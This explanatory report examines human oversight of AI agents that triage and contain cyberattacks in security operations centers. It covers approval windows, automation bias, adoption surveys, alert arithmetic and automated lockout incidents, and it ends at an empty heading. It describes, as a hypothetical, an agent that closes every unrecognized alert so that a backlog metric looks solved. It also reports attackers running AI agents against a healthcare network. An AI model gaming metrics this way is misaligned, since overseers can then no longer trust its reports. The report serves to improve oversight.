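# Human Oversight of AI Agents That Respond to Cyberattacks in Security Operations Centers

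## What does a security operations center do, and what is it handing to AI agents?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organization's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Its work begins with alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some activity may be an attack. Most alerts have a harmless cause, and the SOC has to find the few that do not. Some organizations staff their own SOC around the clock. Others pay an outside firm to watch at night or to take the first look at each alert, as Crowley reports in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026).

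Analysts used to make most of the judgments in this work, with help from software that followed fixed instructions. SOCs now give part of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose their own next steps and use tools to carry them out. Some agents collect evidence and leave the rest to a person. Others can close an alert, lock an employee's account or cut a machine off the network before anyone has looked at the evidence. Whether people still control the response depends on which of these decisions the agent may make alone, and on what the person responsible can find out and change in the time available.

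### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an accounts clerk signs in to a laptop at a company's Manchester office at 17:30. At 18:10, a second sign-in with the clerk's name and correct password reaches the same laptop from an internet address in Brazil. Analysts call this pattern "impossible travel" because nobody could make the trip that fast. Someone may have stolen the password, or the clerk may have gone home and connected from a computer whose privacy service routes its traffic through Brazil.

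The company collects its login records in a security information and event management system (SIEM), essentially a searchable store of logs from many machines with detection rules that run on them. One rule compares the two locations and raises an alert. A minute later, endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which monitors the programs running on the laptop, raises a second alert because one of them is listing the other accounts on the company network.

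A Tier 1 analyst now performs triage, deciding whether the alert is malicious, benign or in need of further investigation. The analyst searches the SIEM for earlier logins from Brazil, checks whether the clerk uses a privacy service, and perhaps calls the clerk. If the login has an innocent explanation, the analyst dismisses the alert (closes it as benign), which is a decision not to respond. Otherwise the alert goes to a Tier 2 analyst, who works out which files the session opened and which other machines it tried to reach. Tier 3 analysts do slower specialist work, such as examining the laptop forensically and searching other machines for traces of the same intruder. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes this standard division of labor. In a small team, one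 person may do all three jobs.

Once someone judges the threat real enough, the SOC moves to containment, which means limiting a suspected attack. An analyst can use the EDR software to isolate the laptop so that it can reach only the security console, and can also disable the account and end its open sessions. The last step is recovery, in which technicians clean or rebuild the laptop, the clerk gets a new password, and the machine goes back on the network. Some SOCs do all of this themselves, but Crowley notes that in other organizations a separate incident response team takes over.

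The stages do not always come in that order. An analyst who fears that the intruder will reach a server within minutes may isolate the laptop during triage, with little evidence, and investigate afterwards. An agent can take the same risk in seconds, and on every alert in the queue.

### From playbooks to agents

SOCs automated parts of this path with playbooks long before language models. A playbook is a fixed sequence of response steps that security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs when set conditions are met. A playbook for the clerk's login might end all sessions and open a ticket when two logins occur within an hour from places more than 500 miles apart and neither IP address belongs to a known privacy service. A playbook can be badly wrong, but an engineer can read every branch of it before it goes live.

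An agent instead gets the alert and a set of tools, such as log search, the EDR console and the staff directory. It picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next. It may check the clerk's calendar first on one alert and start with the mail logs on a nearly identical one the next day. An agent that has ten tools and takes eight steps can choose among 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, sequences of tools, not counting the different searches it might type into each tool. Engineers can't list or test all of these sequences in advance.

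*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) borrows a distinction from robotics between automation, which executes predefined tasks, and autonomy, in which a system adapts its actions to situations its designers never programmed. The paper is mostly about tools that attack systems to test them. An older web scanner flags whatever matches a known signature, whereas an agent decides which part of a site looks promising and writes its own exploit. Mayoral-Vilches worries that buyers will stop supervising a tool because it is marketed as autonomous, even though it cannot adapt. SOCs seem at least as likely to make the reverse mistake of treating an adaptive agent as fixed automation. A team that reviews an agent only once, before launch, as it would review a playbook, has seen only a few of the paths the agent can take.

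What the team can list beforehand is the agent's tools and permissions. Those fall under four powers, which a SOC can hand over separately.

| Power | What the agent does about the clerk's login | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Searches login records, the laptop's activity and the clerk's travel plans | Later decisions rest on missing or misread facts |
| Giving a verdict | Labels the login malicious, benign or unclear, with reasons | An analyst may adopt the wrong label |
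| Dismissing the alert | Closes it as benign | An intruder keeps access and nobody is looking |
| Containing the threat | Isolates the laptop or disables the account | The clerk, and any process that depends on the account, stops working |

Mistaken dismissals are harder to find than mistaken containment, although dismissal seems the milder power because closing an alert changes nothing on the network. An employee whose laptop is cut off for no reason will call within minutes, but nobody calls about an attack that the SOC has filed as harmless. The usual measures do not help much. Ndichu and colleagues define a false positive rate, the share of benign alerts that analysts judge malicious, and an uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. An agent that closes every alert it does not recognize reduces the uninvestigated rate to zero. A manager who watches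 that rate will think the backlog is solved, and can only learn how many attacks were dismissed by having someone reopen a sample of closed alerts. Dismissal without a person also predates agents, since SOCs already use filtering software that suppresses probable false positives before they reach an analyst's queue.

Containment can go wrong even when the agent's verdict is correct. *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026), a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive by the automation vendor Tines, describes an agent that finds suspicious activity in a service account, which is an account used by software instead of a person. The account supports payment processing. The agent may be right that an attacker has the account, but disabling it may still stop customers from paying. Whether that disruption is acceptable depends on the business and can't be determined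 from a confidence score for the threat.

### In, on and after the loop

For each power it gives an agent, the SOC also has to decide when a person reviews the agent's actions. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action, such as isolating a laptop, and waits for an analyst to approve or refuse it. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the laptop while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. With audit after the fact, someone reads the agent's records hours or days later. The auditor can reconnect the laptop and tighten the agent's permissions, but cannot recover the evening the clerk lost.

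Writers use these terms differently. Mayoral-Vilches counts even later review as human in the loop, because anyone who can veto the output is part of the decision. The paper cites XBOW, an agent that searches for software flaws. Its makers said it required no human input, yet their security team reviewed its reports before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for such reports. This usage helps in challenging a marketing claim but is less useful for containment, where it matters to the clerk whether the laptop was already offline when the person looked.

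A SOC can oversee the same agent differently depending on the task. A cautious SOC might let the agent gather evidence freely, audit a sample of the alerts it dismisses, let it act on laptops while a human monitors and can intervene, and require human approval before it acts on servers. Saying that a SOC "keeps a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of the agent's actions this covers.

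### What makes oversight meaningful

A person can occupy any of these positions and still have no influence on what happens. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to say what the person needs. Their group spans computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, and it starts from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person oversees a system effectively, they argue, if and only if that person meets four conditions:

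- **Causal power.** The person can change the relevant outcome. Observers fail this condition, and so do people who hold what the paper calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that is not connected to anything.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what the risk is, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
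- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any of the available actions and then follow through. Exhaustion can remove this ability, and so can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects.

The paper argues that meeting the first three conditions makes someone morally responsible for an outcome, so it defines effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much of each is enough because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different things. This makes the account hard to refute, but it also gives people designing approval screens few numbers to work with.

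Sterz and colleagues do not include time among the four conditions, but treat time pressure as something that erodes them. A few seconds to react can deprive a person of knowledge, and a button that works only for an instant can deprive a person of power. Enough time to act is still worth listing separately in a SOC, because time is the one quantity that the SOC sets directly, by choosing how long the agent waits. It is strictly redundant as a fifth condition, since someone who knows enough and can act on it has had the time. But a team that has checked its buttons, training and motives can still undo all of that work by setting too short a timeout.

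In the earlier example of the clerk's laptop, the agent has investigated and recommends isolation. A window shows the analyst the recommendation, a confidence score and three lines of reasons, with buttons to approve or refuse. The analyst has 20 seconds to decide, and by definition this counts as having a human in the loop.

Whether the analyst has causal power depends on what happens when the countdown ends, which the window may not show. If the laptop goes offline by default, the analyst has a brief veto. If the request lapses instead, an analyst who is away from the desk lets a possible intruder carry on. Tines's article sensibly warns that silence should not turn into accidental permission, but silence has a consequence under either rule. The stop button on a factory robot is an easier case because pressing it usually leaves things safer. A SOC has no equivalent safe default, since there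 is a risk in both isolating the laptop and refusing to isolate it.

The 20-second limit most restricts what the analyst can know. The analyst would want to know whether the clerk uses a privacy service, whether the second sign-in did anything a clerk would not do, and whether tonight's payroll runs from that laptop. Twenty seconds is long enough to read those facts if they are on the screen, but too short to look them up, and the agent chose what is on the screen. The analyst is therefore checking the agent's conclusion against evidence the agent selected. The analyst will catch a conclusion that does not follow from the reasons given, but is unlikely to notice that the agent never opened a relevant log.

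Deciding quickly does not by itself mean that an analyst lacks self-control. Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot arm strikes someone has made a real decision. But the analyst has much less basis for a fast reaction, because the worker can see the arm, while the analyst reads a sentence about a danger written by the system under supervision.

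Analysts' intentions depend partly on how the SOC arranges their job. If refusing a recommendation means writing a report and approving it takes one click, some analysts will approve against their own judgment. Sterz and colleagues mention this effect of accountability rules. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions with workshops and research on work design, says that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests, but suggests that more motivating work could make fitting intentions more likely.

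Two habits weaken these conditions further, and people often confuse them. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation even though available evidence contradicts it. For example, an analyst reads on the screen that the clerk uses a privacy service with an exit in Brazil, but approves the isolation anyway because the score is 94%. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, as when the analyst has stopped reading the reasons. Complacency develops when the system is usually right. Suppose that the agent is wrong in one isolation request out of 200. An analyst who approves every request unread is then right 99.5% of the time, and a supervisor who looks only at outcomes will struggle to tell that analyst from a careful one. Sterz and colleagues, who discuss both habits under the heading of automation bias, point out that it is rational to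 shift attention elsewhere when a system works well. They borrow the term "learned carelessness" from the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey for what follows when nothing goes wrong for a while.

So a 20-second approval can be real oversight only in the narrow set of cases where the deciding facts fit on one screen, the analyst already knows what they mean, and a refusal would stop the action. In other cases, the SOC gets only a record that the analyst approved the action. If the moral argument is right, that analyst was not in a position to be responsible for the result, whether or not the law holds them responsible.

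### How far the handover had gone by late 2026

Most published figures on adoption come from companies that sell the technology. The most detailed figures on the four powers come from *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB conducted for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. In August 2026, it reported that 40% of respondents were running AI in their SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. For containment, 13% give AI read-only access, 44% let it recommend actions that a person then executes, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% extend this to medium-risk actions. Nobody reported full autonomy without supervision.

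Those last two groups add up to 43%. If the question went only to teams that already run AI, as the questions around it did, that is about 17% of everyone surveyed. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a similar figure. Darktrace, which also sells AI security products, commissioned a survey of 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. In it, 14% said AI could act independently in their SOC, including some remediation, while 70% said it acted only with human approval. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the surveys were most of a year apart and the two vendors worded their questions differently.

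Dismissing alerts has attracted less attention, though by Kohgadai's figures SOCs have delegated it to AI to about the same extent. In 57% of the SOCs that use AI, a person must review every verdict before the alert is closed. In the others, some alerts presumably close without anyone reading them. Senior analysts spot-check a sample in 40% of the SOCs that use AI.

It is less clear how much of this involves agents in the strict sense. In Darktrace's survey, 67% of respondents said that they had agentic AI in their security tools. The consultancy Gartner, in an estimate relayed by the vendor Dropzone AI, put the market penetration of AI SOC agents in 2026 at 1% to 5%. Gartner's category covers only stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools, which explains part of the gap. Confusion probably explains a larger part, and Darktrace itself suspects that some respondents misidentify the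 AI they have. In the same survey, 18% of chief information security officers said that AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace interprets this as executives overestimating their own deployments. That may be right, but the survey did not pair executives with analysts from the same organization, and people in analyst and responder jobs made up only about 8% of the sample.

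Much of the use of AI is also informal. The training company SANS Institute surveyed 444 practitioners for its 2026 report, with funding from sponsors including the security vendor Horizon3.ai. Crowley found that 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot outside a defined workflow is relying on it, at least partly, to judge whether the alert is a real threat, and no one has been assigned to check that judgment.

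At least one product on general sale can lock down accounts without prior approval. In July 2026 Blackpoint Cyber, which provides security monitoring through the firms that run other companies' computer systems, released an agent for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. Lagonsin reports in *Blackpoint launches AI tool to halt identity attacks* (2026) that the agent can suspend an account, force a password reset and cut open sessions when its confidence in a threat passes a threshold. It records its reasons, and sends cases below the threshold to an analyst with those reasons attached. The threats it handles include impossible travel, the pattern in the clerk's case. Blackpoint says the agent contains a threat in under two minutes on average and 21 seconds at best. A 20-second wait for approval would nearly double the best time.

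Before Blackpoint let its agent suspend accounts, the company limited it to recommendations for a long time while analysts asked of each case whether they would have done exactly the same, its chief executive, Gagan Singh, says in Fairfield's *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (2026). The company also says that its analysts set the agent's boundaries. This is serious preparation, and it partly answers the worry that nobody can list every possible path. But the agent continues to retrain on analysts' decisions, so the version now suspending accounts is not quite the one they checked, and confidence in it depends on Blackpoint's assurance that validation continues. Neither Lagonsin nor Fairfield reports how often accounts are wrongly suspended or how long it takes an employee to get one back.

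## Why do security teams want to act without waiting for a person?

Security teams have two reasons for letting software close alerts and isolate machines on its own. Analysts get more alerts than they can read, and an intruder may do serious damage before anyone approves a response. Alert overload mainly justifies delegating triage and dismissal, while the need for speed mainly justifies delegating containment, so a SOC can accept one argument without the other.

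### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's systems record 1,000,000 events a day, and 10 of them belong to attacks. The detection software catches 95% of the attack events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the benign ones. On an average day it raises 9.5 true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 events, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

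9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

When attacks are rare, a detector can classify 99.9% of events correctly and an analyst who opens an alert can still have less than a 1 in 100 chance of looking at an attack. People tend to overlook this because they ignore how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the argument to computer security, using the example of a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 benign records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real.

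The table shows what different improvements would do for the company with 10 attack events a day.

| Detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every attack | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Flags 0.01% of benign events | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Flags 0.001% of benign events | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

Catching more attacks barely helps the analyst, because benign events are so numerous that they cause nearly all the alerts. Axelsson also claimed that when few alarms are real, the person on duty learns to ignore all of them, even if there are few enough alarms to investigate. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection at the time. Axelsson relied on research on power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false.

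The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that triages the alerts. Suppose it judges 95% of the real attacks and 95% of the benign alerts correctly. It then passes 9 attacks and 50 benign alerts to a person each day, so the analyst reads 59 alerts instead of 1,010. But it closes a real attack about every other day. An agent that closed every alert would judge about 99% of them correctly, so a vendor's accuracy figure means very little unless it separates attacks from benign alerts.

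### What alert logs and analysts show

SOCs rarely let outsiders count their alerts. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research facility in Illinois with thousands of servers and a nine-person SOC. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that NCSA's network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 on, the tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Legitimate activity caused at least 49% of these, and failed attacks caused 27%. The researchers could not explain another 24%.

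Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts in that later period, or 0.01%. Even this share makes attacks look more common than they were, because the alerts came from only three known attacks in 19 months. One noisy break-in produced 1,101 of them, and the other two attacks produced 13.

A router that automatically blocks suspicious addresses handled 45% of the alerts, which left 13,764 a day. At one minute per alert, reading a day's alerts would take 229 hours, or more than 25 hours for each of the nine staff. So at NCSA, at least, there were more alerts than the staff could read. Yang and colleagues warn against generalizing from one SOC, and this one guards an unusually open network that researchers worldwide may log in to. But they counted only network alerts, so the full load was higher.

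Reading alerts faster would not have caught every attack either. Of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, four set off no relevant network alert. The SOC learned of two from the owners of the hijacked accounts and of the other two through other tools or outside parties.

Analysts describe the load in similar terms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, and it includes what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly finds what it looks for but the activity has a legitimate explanation. These made up most of the alerts the interviewees complained about. A typical example is an alert about an outdated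 version of Java that the company knows about and has decided to keep.

The detector is already right about the Java version, so making it more accurate will not remove that alert. Someone has to know what the company decided. This is a reasonable argument for agents, because they can search change records and staff directories far faster than an analyst can. But those records do not always contain the explanation. The most persistent "attacker" in the NCSA logs, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a SOC member had set up without documenting it.

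There is less evidence on alert fatigue, the decline in attention and decision quality caused by too many alerts, most of them false. Besides the false positive and uninvestigated rates, Ndichu and colleagues define a third measure, the drop in an analyst's accuracy between the start of a shift and some hours later. This measure comes closest to what people mean by fatigue, but the survey's evidence for such a drop consists of analysts' own perceptions, recorded by Alahmadi and colleagues, and practitioner reports. It is well established that analysts have too many alerts, but not how much their judgment of alerts worsens during a shift.

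Vendor polls produce more dramatic numbers. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a poll by Vectra, a company that sells threat detection, in which respondents said that 62% of alerts are ignored and 71% of respondents worried every week about missing an attack. The 62% figure is based on respondents' recollection, not a count, and the poll didn't measure how many of the ignored alerts mattered. At NCSA, analysts could safely have ignored about half of their alerts.

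### Cutting the alerts instead

A SOC with too many alerts could try to produce fewer of them before giving an agent any decisions. Some detection rules are bad. One of Alahmadi's interviewees had a customer who sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a fold-down side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing low-noise rules, discusses a complaint by Vermeer and colleagues that machine learning in SOCs is an "end of pipe" solution, which accepts the excess alerts and sorts them afterwards. Better rules would prevent those alerts. But rule writers often keep rules loose to catch variants of an attack, and tighter rules could miss some of them.

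The usual compromise is to keep the noisy rule and add an exception. For example, one public rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer, including those for its built-in antivirus software. Upgrades of that software delete and recreate the tasks, so in 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The false alarms stopped, but an intruder who controls a machine account can now delete the tasks without setting off the rule.

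Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, measured what happens to such exceptions. They used a program to find these exclusions in 8,234 revisions, over nine years, of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers were no quicker to revisit an exclusion when the rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique. Attackers can also exploit many of the exclusions. Among those that name a file or its location, 64.1% would exempt any program that an ordinary user gave the right name.

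The paper's plausible explanation for why exclusions last is that people review a rule when it bothers them, and an exclusion stops it from bothering them. The data come from a shared collection whose maintainers serve many organizations, so an individual SOC may manage its exclusions better or worse. Only one author checked the program's output by hand, on a sample of 120 revisions, and confirmed about 83% of the exclusions it had flagged.

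An exclusion in effect dismisses every future alert of a certain kind, and nobody looks at those events when they happen. Tuning therefore does not keep a person in charge of each dismissal, as critics of autonomous agents might hope it would. Using an agent even has an advantage, because an auditor can reopen an alert that the agent closed, whereas an excluded event never becomes an alert.

Risk-based alerting is meant to avoid both problems by keeping every alert and changing the order in which people read them. Software gives each alert a risk score that depends partly on what else has happened to the same machine or user. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one laptop in a day are worth investigating.

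Many SOCs reported good results with this method, but nobody had tested it systematically until Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. They assembled eight sets of alerts, each labeled as true or false, and tried five possible signs of risk:

- the severity level that the rule's author assigned;
- many alerts close together;
- many different types of alert close together;
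- a rare type of alert;
- an alert that does not recur at regular intervals.

They then combined the five into one score. They set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven, to avoid overstating the method's performance.

The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The combined score averaged 0.92, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. One dataset contained 44 true alerts among 9,186. An analyst who read only the top 10% by combined score would find 43 of them, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. True alerts are rare enough that the analyst would still read about 21 alerts for every true one, but that workload is feasible.

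Variety of alert types was the best single sign, at 0.87, while rarity did no better than chance. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that three real attacks stood out for their rare combinations of alerts. But they add up rarity across every different type of alert on a machine, so their score also rises with variety, which may be why the attacks stood out.

These results need some caution because only one of the eight datasets recorded real activity at a company, and even there the researchers simulated the attack. They also did not measure fatigue. The best version delays each score by about 30 minutes because it looks at what happens after an alert, as well as before, to judge whether the alert belongs to a cluster. Without that delay, its average falls to 0.75, barely above the severity ranking, although it still beat that ranking on the two datasets where attacks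 were rarest. Uetz and colleagues call the delay manageable, which seems generous. They are more convincing when they ask that anyone selling a language model for triage first show that it beats their method, which processed 413 alerts a second on one thread of a desktop computer.

### How fast intruders move and how fast people respond

Waiting half an hour for a person may be too long. Security companies measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the interval between compromising a first machine and moving to another. European Business Review's *Μόλις 29 λεπτά χρειάζονται οι hackers* ("Hackers need just 29 minutes") puts the average at 29 minutes. Attackers who already have somebody's password take eight minutes on average to log in with it, according to figures from the software company Elastic reported in Pogorelec's (2026) *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*.

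Attackers who use AI agents can be faster. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organization that the security company CrowdStrike reconstructed. The attack used two agents, one to choose the tasks and one to carry them out. After the organization's defenses blocked their first attempt, the agents took 29 seconds to switch to another method and go after the domain controller, the server that checks passwords for the whole network. Seventeen minutes later, they had extracted five scrambled passwords from that server.

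In Nicole (2026), *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says the company tracked 26 such attackers in 30 days. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that Microsoft also says AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes. Both companies sell defenses against fast attacks. CrowdStrike could study the Argentine campaign and three others because the attackers had left their agent software in openly accessible folders. More careful attackers may work at a different pace.

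Other vendors are less alarmed. Rapid7 reports that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt agents. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that the AI hype "didn't deliver a sea change for practical defense". Reports on past incidents will lag behind a change this recent, so neither offers much reassurance about next year. For now, attacks as fast as the Argentine one seem to happen, but only in a minority of cases.

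Good measurements of human response times are scarcer. Yang and colleagues reconstructed one case minute by minute. At 03:42 on November 10, 2021, an attacker got into a database server at NCSA through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11, 3 hours and 27 minutes after the alert. That delay is about seven times the average breakout time and twelve times the 17 minutes in Argentina. In the meantime, the attacker made more than 5,000 connections from the server to guess passwords on other organizations' machines.

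The time of day probably mattered. NCSA's SOC runs around the clock but has fewer staff at night. In its incident reports from 2002 to 2022, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during the working day, most often between 8 and 10 a.m.

Nearly all of the 207-minute delay came before anyone noticed the attack, and the analyst blocked the server immediately after recognizing it. Software that noticed sooner and called someone would have saved most of that time. The signal was clear, since the server produced 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with 0.14 for an average machine at NCSA. The case is strong evidence for automated triage, but much weaker evidence for letting software contain attacks without approval.

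Approval also takes time. If an agent needs three minutes to investigate an attack like the Argentine one, a person has at most 14 minutes to answer before the passwords are stolen. Someone on shift can usually answer in that time, but someone asleep at home may not. The 29-second change of tactics is a less useful deadline, because a new tactic does no harm until it succeeds. A SOC needs to know how many intrusions leave less time than its own staff take to answer at night, and it cannot learn this from an average breakout time.

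### How much of a response is urgent?

In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Aubley says that it is "time to take AI off the leash" so that defenders can find and fix threats at machine speed. A 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target shows why this appeals to people. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a $1.6 million detector that Target had recently installed found the malware. The company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, and the attackers stole customers' card data. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off.

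Alahmadi and colleagues say this was a common choice, because most SOCs did not trust tools with so many false alarms to take actions that might disrupt the business. The example of the company with 1,000,000 events supports that distrust. If the company isolated a machine on every alert, it would isolate 1,000 machines a day by mistake and only 9 or 10 correctly. Even if the 95% accurate agent checked each alert first, the company would still isolate 50 machines by mistake for every 9 it should have isolated. Hurried defensive actions have also caused serious outages. Acting quickly is valuable only when the evidence is much better than a typical alert provides.

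Most of a response isn't urgent. At NCSA, staff isolated the database server at 07:11 and confirmed around 08:10 that a downloaded file was malicious. They restricted outside access to similar databases at about 18:00, and on December 23 they restored a copy of the server for forensic study. Only the isolation needed to happen within minutes. Some attacks are also less urgent than others. Another of the 11 cases involved someone using an internal account to mine Bitcoin, which wastes computing power but could probably wait a short while for an analyst.

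NCSA was already taking some actions without waiting for a person, though. While the analysts were still unaware of the database attack, the attacker was scanning at least 35 NCSA machines for weaknesses, and the automatic router blocked those attempts. Of the 6.5 million alerts the router handled between December 2020 and July 2022, about 2.5 million, or 39%, had benign causes, such as scans by security firms that NCSA was working with. The SOC could tolerate that error rate because a mistaken block only shuts out one address for a while, but the same rate would be intolerable for an agent that disables employees' accounts.

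The router follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. After the study, the SOC gave it a new rule against repeated login attempts like those from the hijacked server. When an attack is this obvious and a block would disrupt little, a SOC can act in seconds without an agent. Agents are more useful on alerts like the clerk's login from Brazil, where someone has to piece together mixed evidence, but a person's second opinion is also most useful on those alerts. The difficult cases are both ambiguous and fast, and the SOC has to weigh the harm a few minutes' delay would do against the harm of acting on a wrong verdict.

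## What has gone wrong when security systems acted automatically?

Defensive actions have locked employees out of their accounts, taken websites offline and led hospitals to turn patients away. In the best-documented cases, the harm came from fixed rules or human decisions, and no AI agent was involved. But an agent that disables accounts or removes files uses the same controls and can misuse them in the same ways.

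### Microsoft's false alerts about leaked passwords

On Saturday, April 19, 2025, people at many organizations could not sign in to their Microsoft accounts because Entra ID, the Microsoft service that checks who is signing in, had labeled their credentials as leaked. The most detailed first-hand account is Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), by an administrator who lost access to Teams that morning. It reprints the explanation Microsoft's support staff gave customers.

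When someone signs in, Entra issues a refresh token, data that keeps their apps signed in without asking for the password again. Anyone who steals the token may be able to use the account, so Microsoft normally logs only information about tokens, not the tokens themselves. On Friday, April 18, the company noticed that it had been storing some users' actual tokens in its internal logs. It fixed the logging and invalidated those tokens as a precaution, although it had no sign of misuse.

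Invalidation alone would only have made people sign in again, but it also unintentionally triggered alerts that their credentials might be compromised. Administrators then saw an error code that, according to TechNadu's *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout*, appears when a conditional access policy refuses a sign-in. These policies set who may sign in and under what conditions, and organizations commonly use them to block high-risk users. Microsoft's software therefore raised false alerts, and the policies blocked sign-ins in response without a person reviewing any individual account.

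Many administrators at first thought Microsoft had launched a faulty detector that wrongly matched their passwords to leaked ones, because a new application called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in their logs just before the trouble. In the organization that Office 365 for IT Pros describes, the application arrived at 05:00:42 UTC and canceled the administrator's tokens at 05:01. Wancore reports that Microsoft told one customer the application's rollout was to blame, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025) mentions another customer who heard that it was a regional outage.

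Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) presents the theory and Microsoft's later explanation as if they were the same, but they differ on what went wrong. In the theory, software compared passwords and made false matches, whereas Microsoft said the alerts were a side effect of canceling tokens and had nothing to do with passwords. Microsoft's explanation fits the evidence better. It accounts for Petri's observation that the lockouts also hit people who sign in without a password, and Microsoft could well have used the new application to cancel the tokens. A spokesperson also confirmed to TechRadar that Microsoft had "inadvertently generated" the alerts. Still, outsiders can't check most of this, and Microsoft's statement contains at least one apparent mistake. Microsoft dates the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, April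 20, but the log entry from 05:01 is from Saturday.

Nobody has published a total for the lockouts. An employee of a company that manages other firms' computers wrote on Reddit that about a third of its accounts had been locked, and a security monitoring provider reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight across many customers. Both figures come from anonymous posts, and the second counts notifications, not locked accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros described an organization with only one affected account.

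People noticed the problem because they could not work, and administrators figured out what had happened by comparing notes online. Microsoft's service health page did not mention it. Restoring one person's access was easy. The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros reset the password, and others marked the affected users as safe. Petri advises administrators to check the time of each warning before clearing it, since a genuine one could be hidden among the false ones.

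A customer could have stopped most of the lockouts by requiring a second sign of compromise. One administrator quoted by TechRadar saw no risky sign-ins or other detections, and everyone affected used multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. The leaked-credential alert alone had moved these users from zero risk to high risk. A rule that alerted a person when several accounts became high-risk in the same hour would also have helped. A surge doesn't prove that the alerts are false, since a real leak can expose many accounts at once. But a thief could have done little with a password alone, so waiting for someone to look would have added little risk.

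### Protection software that removed legitimate files

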